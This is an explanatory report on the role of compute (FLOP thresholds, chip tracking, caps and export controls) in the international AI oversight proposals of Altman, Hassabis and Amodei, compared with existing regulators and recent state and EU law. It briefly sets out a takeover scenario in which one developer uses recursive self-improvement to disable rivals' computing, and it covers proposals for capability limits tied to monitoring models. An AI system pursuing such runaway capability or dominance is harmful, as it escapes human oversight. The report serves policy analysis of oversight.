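# Compute in the proposals of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei for international AI oversight

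## What compute could do for an oversight body

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023 each has called for an outside body to oversee such models. The templates in this debate are existing institutions: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the European physics laboratory CERN, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, and the authority that certifies American aircraft.

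Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and aviation engineers can test wings, but an AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can send across a border. Much of the debate over AI oversight is therefore about computing power, or "compute", which means both the processing that developers use to train and run models and the chips that supply it. An oversight body could use compute to decide which developers to oversee, limit what they build, monitor what they are doing, or punish them. These powers are very different, and a proposal that mentions compute may include any of them or none.

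### Compute and FLOP

Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The usual unit for this arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of real numbers stored in rounded form. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes the total compute used to train a model from the speed of the hardware, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Its example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second. A week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 4,400 for twelve weeks. In practice it would need more, because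 chips fall short of their rated speed in real training runs. The A100 dates from 2020 and newer chips are much faster, but the calculation helps explain why so few companies come near the thresholds.

An inspector who counts a company's chips learns how fast the company could compute. To learn how much training it has done, the inspector must also find out how long the chips ran and what they were used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

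When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard way to measure training compute. They argued for counting only pre-training, the large initial run. Fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a model, usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside a small robotics model. Legislators in the EU and California chose to count everything. That choice now looks better, because developers have begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and mostly comes after the initial run.

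Regulators are interested in compute because it is the one ingredient of AI that they can physically get hold of. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast it with data and algorithms, which people can copy and share almost effortlessly. The group, which included researchers at OpenAI, identified four properties that make compute useful for governance. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller can refuse to supply them. Compute is quantifiable, so it can be reported and checked. Finally, a small number of firms control key steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company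 ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines for that last step.

Compute also has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before a training run starts. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. However, every author cited here concedes that compute is a poor guide to danger. Some models trained with enormous compute are harmless, and Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models, for instance in military use, could do serious harm with very little compute.

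### Trigger, cap, tracking and denial

A trigger is a compute threshold that determines only which models or developers a rule covers. The European Union's threshold is one example. A developer that crosses it may continue training but must test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this use and warns against going further. It proposes using compute as an initial filter and capability thresholds (levels of tested ability, such as skill at cyberattacks) to determine when a developer needs additional safety measures. Heim and Koessler give compute and capability thresholds the same roles.

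A compute cap is an upper limit on how much compute a developer may use, or on how fast that amount may grow. A treaty might, for example, forbid any training run above 10^27 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues also list a physical version, in which limits on the networking between chips would stop an owner from joining enough of them for a very large run. Setting the number accurately matters far more for a cap than for a trigger, because a cap set too low stops a harmless developer's research, while a trigger set too low only adds unnecessary paperwork.

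An overseer can also track compute continuously. Chip tracking means recording who holds AI chips, where they are and, in stronger versions, what the holders do with them. The fullest version would be an international chip registry. A modest national one existed on paper for a time under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required the owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report them, whether or not they trained anything there. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An overseer could learn from a registry how much computing capacity each holder has, but would need further techniques, such as privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads, to learn how it is used.

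Finally, a government can withhold chips, or the equipment for making them, from a developer or a country, as the United States does to China through export controls. How well this works depends on how well the chips are tracked. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter controls, amid allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. Export controls also differ from the sanctions an oversight body would need, which would follow a breach and end when the offender complied. If a country is denied chips whatever its developers do, the denial gives it no reason to change their behaviour.

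### A yardstick for enforcement

All four uses of compute can appear in a speech or an essay without anyone having worked out how they would operate. To tell a mechanism from a mention, it helps to have a fixed test. The following one is this reference's own, and none of the three executives has proposed or accepted it. A proposal contains an enforcement mechanism if it names:

1. what the body measures;
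2. who does the measuring;
3. what right of access the measurers have;
4. what follows a breach;
5. who has the power to impose that consequence.

The test measures only whether a scheme covers all five items. A scheme that does can still fail if it has too few inspectors or too small a penalty, and a scheme may still do good as a forum or a laboratory without covering any of them. But any item a proposal leaves out would give a company or government that wanted to ignore the rules an obvious way to do so.

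### The borrowed institutions

The IAEA has the most complete oversight system of the four. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports what enters, leaves and remains in each zone of each facility. Inspectors visit, compare their own measurements with the accounts, and leave seals and cameras behind. For plutonium, they look for a discrepancy of 8 kilograms, which the agency considers roughly enough to make a bomb. States that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension from 1997, let inspectors into places outside the declared facilities at short notice. If the agency's Board of Governors finds a state in breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. States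 accept this partly because the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and the agency provides help, which the Board can cut off.

The IAEA's weak point is enforcement. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a sanction, and a determined state can walk out. North Korea joined the agency in 1974, left in 1994 and also expelled its inspectors, as Quartz recounted when OpenAI's leaders called in 2023 for an IAEA for superintelligence. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. Enforcement went further against Iran, which the IAEA's Board reported to the Council in 2006, and sanctions followed that year. The five recognised nuclear powers choose for themselves which facilities to open to inspectors, and an AI agency would meet its hardest cases in countries of that rank. Physics also fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb requires, whereas better algorithms keep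 lowering the compute needed for a given level of AI ability. An agency that counted FLOP would therefore have to keep revising its threshold, the equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium.

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to pool money and expertise for physics that no single country could afford, and it has no policing role. It mainly provides its members with shared equipment, above all the Large Hadron Collider, which took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers over a decade to design and build. Each member state has two delegates and one vote on the governing council, which decides by simple majority. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out that a CERN for AI would need its own data centres and scarce chips. Members would buy this compute together. The body would also depend on companies for access to their best models unless a law obliged them to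 share, and CERN's structure provides no such law. The council's best-known penalty, the suspension of Russia's observer status in March 2022, restricted Russia's participation in CERN but not its activities at home.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that polices American stockbroking firms and is funded by their fees. It writes rules, examines members' books and can fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law forbids almost any firm to deal in securities with the public unless it is a member, so expulsion closes the business. Without that law, a firm could avoid a fine by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The law is unsettled on how far a private body may act on its own. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped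 FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the Commission had reviewed the decision.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an American government agency, and its power rests on a rule that nobody may fly a civil aircraft in the United States without a certificate of airworthiness. A manufacturer must win approval for the design, through analysis and ground and flight tests, and then for the production line, and each aircraft needs its own certificate. The FAA can suspend or revoke any of these. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people, and the aircraft stayed out of service for twenty months. The case also showed the system's weakness, since the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft better than its officials did. A regulator of AI models would probably be tempted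 to delegate in the same way. Like FINRA, the FAA is a national body, and its certificates count abroad only because other governments agree to recognise them.

### Compute thresholds already in law

While the executives were proposing new institutions, legislators wrote compute into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk page for *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the same article requires it to amend the threshold when technological progress makes that necessary.

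Whether it will do so soon is uncertain. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Heim and Koessler had estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which means the largest runs grow tenfold in roughly twenty months. It is also debatable whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute, but falling prices are a reason to raise it, because they bring smaller and less worrying developers above it.

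California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025, on LegiScan) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California allows up to $1 million for each. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too,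 according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

No federal statute had displaced these laws by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), although a presidential order of December 2025 had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Its sponsors introduced it in July, and one of them is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

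The three enacted laws whose figures appear above use compute only as a trigger. None caps it or makes the loss of chips a penalty. The European law still has all five parts of an enforcement mechanism, because the other parts apply to models and documents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documentation, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines since 2 August 2026. It used the first of these powers in late August, when it sent developers formal questions about safety, security and outside evaluation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the recipients included some of the most advanced developers.

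The California and New York laws give officials less access. They rely on what developers publish and report. State officials can seek penalties afterwards, but neither law provides for inspections of data centres. The developer also does the calculation that determines whether the law applies to it. California's legislature seems to have noticed this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model meets the definition.

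## Altman: from an atomic-energy model to a US-led forum

Altman's proposals run from February 2023 to the end of November 2026, and compute matters most in the earliest of them. In February 2023 he suggested limiting its growth, and three months later he proposed an international agency to track it. When he called for an American-led forum in the *Financial Times* in the summer of 2026, compute was no longer part of the plan.

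### The two posts of 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's essay on how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to a compute cap that limits how fast the compute used for new models grows. In the same paragraph he wanted the major governments to have insight into training runs "above a certain scale", which suggests a trigger based on compute. He also wanted independent audits before release, perhaps an independent review before training began, and public standards for when a developer should stop a run.

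He gave no figure for the limit and named nobody to check it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the largest run becomes 64 times bigger in three years. If the leading companies had agreed to limit growth to a doubling each year, it would have become only eight times bigger. An auditor could have checked such a pledge fairly easily, although better algorithms would have made it less effective.

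On 22 May 2023 Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published a more ambitious plan, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project that major governments would set up and existing efforts would join, or through an agreement, backed by a new organisation, to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year.

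The growth limit from February remained, but it now applied to capability instead of compute. The three men did not explain the change. A limit on capability directly targets what people fear, and a developer cannot get around it with better algorithms. But anyone with access to a company's records can count FLOP, whereas in 2023 the field had no agreed unit of capability for stating an annual rate. Altman's colleagues were still looking for one in November 2026.

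In a different part of the post, on a body "something like an IAEA", the three wrote that "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold" would need to come under an international authority. Compute is only a substitute for capability as the trigger for oversight, and they gave no number for either.

The authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a company deploys a system, and set how securely the company must keep it. These powers all concern AI systems and the companies that run them. The post does not mention inspecting chips or entering data centres. The list also omits stopping a training run, but it ends in "etc.", so it may not be meant as complete.

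In the next sentence, they wrote that tracking compute and energy usage "could go a long way" and gave them some hope that the idea was workable. Tracking the two together makes sense because large computing facilities draw too much power to hide easily from an electricity company. The 53,000 A100 chips that could reach the European threshold in a week would draw about 21 megawatts at their maximum of 400 watts each, before any cooling. But they did not say who would do the tracking, whether it would cover the chips themselves or only their use, or what would happen to a developer whose figures were inconsistent.

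Under the plan, companies could begin by voluntarily adopting elements of what an international authority might one day require, and individual countries could then put them into law. The authority itself would come "eventually". The plan did not oblige anyone, including OpenAI, to take the first step.

The post outlines the first three parts of the five-part yardstick: a quantity to measure, a body to measure it and a right to inspect. The last two are missing. The authority could restrict deployment as one of its routine powers, but the post names no penalty for a company that ignored the restrictions and no government or treaty that would make it obey. The post is clearer about whom the plan should leave alone. It says companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" should be free to develop models without licences or audits, and it warns against watering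 down the focus on superintelligence by applying similar standards to weaker technology.

### Testimony and interviews, 2023 to early 2026

Six days before that post, Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* treated the post as a repeat of his requests there, which is only partly right. His main request to the senators was for a national agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. This is the closest any of his proposals comes to a real sanction, and the May post has nothing like it at the international level.

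At the hearing he also gave his clearest account of compute as a trigger for licensing. He told the senators that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence. The threshold might have to go up or down over time, and would go down as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to set. The bracket in the post a week later presumably reflects the same preference.

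Altman also mentioned chips in answer to the worry that no international scheme could work. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and argued that the chip supply chain, the small number of competitive processors and American power over the companies involved gave the United States a way to set standards that other countries would have to work with. He was presenting chips here as a source of leverage over developers, whereas tracking compute would help an agency find them. He did not go on to propose threatening to withhold chips from a developer that broke the rules.

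In May 2024, on the All-In podcast, Altman again favoured an international agency to test the most powerful systems, and said he worried about regulating too much. To exempt start-ups, he said he would accept a threshold based on the cost of the computers used for training, with $10 billion and $100 billion as examples. He did not seem attached to either figure. Such a threshold is a compute trigger expressed in dollars. Cost is easier to explain to a lay audience than FLOP, but it is a poorer measure because the price of a given amount of compute falls every year, so a fixed dollar threshold would exempt larger and larger training runs.

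Two months later he wrote in the *Washington Post* about a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) described the article as a rallying cry. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found his policy proposals more detailed than before, and listed better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new models for global governance. An agency like the IAEA was now only one of several models he suggested. He also suggested, in half a sentence, a fund that countries could draw on to build up their own computing capacity if they accepted "democratic AI" protocols. This is Altman's only proposal in which compute is clearly the reward for following the rules.

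On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. This is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier. His emphasis had clearly changed, although he could reply that he had meant licences for systems much more powerful than those then on sale.

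Altman returned to the IAEA comparison in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, he said that the world "may need something like an IAEA" for the international coordination of AI, and that it should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. This statement was vaguer than his 2023 proposal and specified no threshold or powers. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* lists the other themes of his speech, including "AI resilience", society's ability to withstand harmful uses such as the design of pathogens with open-source biology models.

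### The forum in the *Financial Times*

OpenAI published a plan in June 2026 for spreading the benefits of AGI. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum* highlights the plan's very strong call for the key actors to coordinate so they could slow AI development if safety required it. Later that month, Altman floated an international standards forum at the G7 summit in France, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He set out the proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July.

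The forum would be international but led by the United States, and its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. It would set accepted safety standards, give impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes Altman's hope that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race. He cited aviation safety, international financial rules and the IAEA, founded early in the Cold War, as precedents.

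Countries would join by committing to the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would then undergo periodic audits and certification in return for reliable access to advanced systems. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026) summarised the bargain similarly. Altman warned that each country might otherwise impose strict limits on its own.

The article, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan printed it in Arabic under the title *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (2026), does not mention compute, chips or data centres. It sets no threshold for deciding which developers the forum would cover, and it includes no tracking. The inducement it offers is access to finished AI systems.

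A comparison of the three chief executives in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) describes a broader inducement, with Altman using access to "models and markets" to secure compliance. Neither the Arabic text nor the passages that SiliconANGLE and ECO quote mention markets. The difference matters because the audits and the access in Altman's scheme seem to apply mainly to companies that want to use advanced AI. A bank in a member country might submit to an audit to keep a dependable supply of the best models. OpenAI or Google DeepMind would not, because each has its own models. To discipline a laboratory, the forum would need to withhold something the laboratory wants. Access to customers abroad is an obvious candidate, and Exame's "markets" would cover it, but Altman did not propose it.

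The bargain looked more credible in July 2026 than it would have a year earlier, because foreign companies had just learned that Washington could cut off their supply. SiliconANGLE reports that in June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily, and that OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the government. However, the power to restrict access came from American export law, and Altman did not explain how an international forum would come to share it.

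Critics focused on enforcement. SiliconANGLE called it the open question, because developers train their models in data centres where outsiders see very little. Analysts at Brookings, the Washington research institute, took up the comparison with finance. They noted that countries which ignored the Financial Action Task Force, the body that sets standards against money laundering, were blacklisted in the financial markets, and that national banking regulators enforced the Basel Committee's capital requirements. Brookings wants similar enforcement for AI standards, whereas Altman had borrowed the standards of international finance without the penalties.

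In the weeks that followed, OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the state laws of California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. In September the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules, which it described as "capability-based". The wording leaves out the compute alternative that the founders had put in brackets in 2023. Yet coverage under the California and New York laws that Lehane praised depends on a count of operations, so OpenAI evidently accepts a compute trigger when legislators write one. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company also called for a coalition led by the United States, and *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the standards were to extend to self-improving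 AI. Altman took the call for global standards to the UN Security Council that week, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Three scenarios for OpenAI's staff

Altman raised compute again in October, in a talk to his employees. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes him going over three proposals that "the industry has discussed". Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) places the meeting in the week of 13 October. The Information broke the story on 19 October, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. Most of what the public knows about the talk comes from other outlets' retellings of that story.

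Altman seemed to favour an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Another possibility, which he called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, was to merge the leading laboratories or place them under one CERN-like organisation that supplied models to member countries.

He called the remaining possibility the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. In it, a single developer achieves recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building their own more capable successors, and gains so much economic power that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the processors used to train and run AI models. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." The name probably comes from a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky used burning all the world's GPUs as a stand-in for the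 kind of drastic act that might stop others from building a catastrophic AI, whereas in Altman's scenario the act serves one company's dominance.

The accounts differ on what the melting means. In Infobae's, the winner cuts off its rivals' access to chips. Inc. Russia describes a company that stops providing compute to everyone else and, at the extreme, can shut down their computing power altogether. Both describe chip denial by a private company. This is the only one of the three scenarios in which compute is decisive in every account.

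It is harder to establish whether Altman gave compute any role in the agency he preferred. Infobae says that the agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and "controlaría" (would monitor or would control) the global consumption of computing capacity. If the verb means control, Altman was suggesting something close to a worldwide cap. Inc. Russia says that the agency would inspect systems, carry out audits and track the use of compute and energy. But it says this just after recalling that OpenAI had proposed such a body in May 2023, and the 2023 post lists the same powers, including tracking both compute and energy, so Inc. Russia may be describing the earlier proposal. The News International lists safety protocols, audits before release and independent verification, but not compute. Correio do Estado mentions standards, inspections and the monitoring of advanced systems,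 and treats the 2023 proposal separately.

None of these outlets quotes Altman on tracking compute, although several quote him on melting GPUs. Journalists most likely filled out a brief mention of an IAEA-like agency with details from the 2023 post, and Infobae then combined the two. This is an inference from how the accounts are written, and a recording or transcript could disprove it. Until one appears, the October meeting is poor evidence that Altman still wants an agency to track compute.

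The surrounding remarks suggest that he had no settled plan. Inc. Russia reports that he complained of few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI development, hardly any of them viable, and said that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its rivals. The company planned to decide within a year which of the three paths to support. It also has a large stake in the choice. Infobae puts its Stargate infrastructure programme at 10 gigawatts of computing capacity and $500 billion of investment, so the limit on compute growth that Altman suggested in 2023 would now restrict those plans. He has never given this as a reason for dropping the idea.

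### A ceiling on capability

By then Altman had begun to talk about slowing down. Ghaffary and Metz, in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, reported that he told staff at a meeting in September that OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, though some might refuse. The companies had no common measure of how far each had progressed.

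In an essay on 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, asked developers to agree on a common ceiling of capability and not exceed it until they could monitor their models better (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). One of his measures was perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in a fixed set of documents. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

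OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, the cross-entropy loss, measured on a sample of its internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the corresponding perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thought new capabilities might appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but said he did not know what they would be. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed ceiling.

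Perplexity is closely related to compute. OpenAI researchers showed in 2020 that the loss, from which perplexity is calculated, falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers put more compute into training. A limit on perplexity therefore works like a cap on pre-training compute that tightens automatically when algorithms improve, which avoids one of the main objections to counting FLOP. But like a compute cap, it misses what a model gains after pre-training, for example from learning to reason step by step. The figures also depend on the text that testers choose, and each laboratory uses different data. Pachocki acknowledged these problems and wanted to combine several measures.

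On 30 November Altman and Brockman adopted limits on superintelligence as OpenAI's position. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," Altman wrote on X, as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and people's own abilities improved. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability, with perplexity and other evaluations as the measure. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor how the models work.

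This goes well beyond the July forum because it would restrict what a company may build. It revives the growth limit of May 2023 and adds a possible unit for measuring it, but it is less detailed on enforcement than the 2023 post. According to InfoCom, OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments might do, and outsiders cannot verify its perplexity figures because they come from private code.

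### The case for Altman's approach

Altman's best argument is that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. In May 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more organisations are trying, and it lies on the path the technology is already taking. If they are right, the realistic choice is between development under some oversight and development under none, and a modest agency that the major powers will join does more good than a ban they will evade.

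Oversight of frontier developers is easier to enforce than a ban, because the overseer has to find only the few developers who can afford the largest training runs. A high threshold also exempts small companies and academic laboratories, which makes the scheme easier to accept and cheaper to run. Altman's preference for capability thresholds over compute thresholds is defensible too, because compute thresholds go out of date quickly. The 2026 forum adds a reason to join, much as the promise of peaceful nuclear technology helped bring states into the IAEA's system.

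OpenAI's recent experience also supports the demand for common rules. InfoCom reports that the company suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, accepting some competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman argues that companies need shared standards because they know too little about one another's practices. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage, which an agreement they all trusted would remove.

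However, the surveillance argument is strongest against stopping AI permanently, which the February 2023 essay had called neither possible nor desirable. It is much weaker against a temporary halt or a slowdown among a handful of companies, and Altman himself now favours limits of that sort. The falling cost of development is also a problem for the agency he proposed. If more organisations can build dangerous systems each year, the agency must watch more of them, and it begins to need the surveillance he wanted to avoid.

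Altman's answer to this difficulty in 2023 was that an agency could find the largest training runs by tracking compute and energy, without watching everyone. A limit on capability needs such a method even more than the agency did, because a developer that intended to exceed the limit would be unlikely to publish its perplexity scores. Neither the July 2026 forum nor the November limits include such a method.

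## Hassabis: from a CERN for AGI to a standards body

Hassabis has at various times called for a scientific panel on AI, an international laboratory, an inspectorate and a testing body. Compute would matter most to the laboratory, which he likens to CERN, because it would need one of the world's largest collections of chips. He has described the people he would like to work there, including philosophers and economists, but not the computing hardware. His July 2026 proposal for a testing body is more modest and much more detailed, and it mentions compute only as something the testers themselves would need.

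### From a climate panel to a shared laboratory

Shortly before Britain's international AI summit in November 2023, Hassabis argued that governments should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and act faster than they had on the climate. According to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted to begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments but cannot regulate emissions. He also hoped for equivalents of CERN, for AI safety, and the IAEA.

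A panel of this kind needs no compute. A safety research laboratory needs good models and enough chips to experiment on them, which is a small share of the chips the industry owns. An inspectorate needs a quantity it can measure, and Hassabis did not say what.

By January 2026 Hassabis was describing a laboratory with a much larger role, in which researchers would take the final steps to AGI together. It would have to build the most advanced systems as well as study their safety, which requires at least as much compute as the leading companies use. He does not seem to have remarked on the change, although it makes compute the main expense instead of a minor one.

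In 2025 he talked mostly about the obstacles. At the Paris AI summit in February he said that rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and he saw the poor record on climate as a bad sign. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported that he had no specific plan for achieving the cooperation he wanted. Two months later, he said he wanted international standards on how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how they deploy them (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

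That same year he also outlined institutions to surround the laboratory. A monitor like the IAEA would deal with unsafe projects, and a "technical UN" would give many countries a say in how the technology is used. The outline makes sense because a shared laboratory has no authority over people who stay outside it. But he did not explain how the monitor would find unsafe projects.

In June 2025, Hassabis said that many countries were researching AI or building and hosting data centres, so any meaningful regulation had to be international (Geo News, *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*, 2025). Data centres are also where an inspector would look for a large training run, but Hassabis mentioned them only to show how far the technology had spread. He added that cooperation looked difficult in the current political climate.

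### The Davos answer

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to give regulators and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company were willing to do the same. "I think so," he replied. He then described his long-held dream of an international CERN for AI, where the best minds would complete the work on AGI rigorously. New Savanna's blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

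Advocates of AI safety applauded. Wright was less enthusiastic, pointing out that the promise is easy to make when nobody expects the other companies to agree. Hassabis went on to say that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in Chang's question, which covered only the big companies.

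There is good reason to insist on some condition for a pause, because if Google DeepMind stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and the world would be little safer. But a condition of worldwide agreement allows a chief executive to support a pause without preparing for one. In July, Hassabis was willing to settle for a slowdown among the leading laboratories, coordinated by an American body.

According to Wright, the question was about pausing work on bigger models. Size is closely tied to compute, so such a pause would amount to a compute cap at the current level. Outsiders could also check this kind of pause most easily, by watching the few data centres able to run larger training jobs. Hassabis replied with a plan for scientific collaboration and did not discuss how anyone would verify that the others had stopped.

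He appeared with Amodei on a panel at the same meeting. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis asks for minimum safety standards for deployment and says that a slightly slower pace might be good, although it would take coordination. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years" from the real world. Amodei answered that the practical way to gain time was to stop selling chips to China. He said the race would then be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work that out. The conversation moved on before Hassabis gave a view on chip sales.

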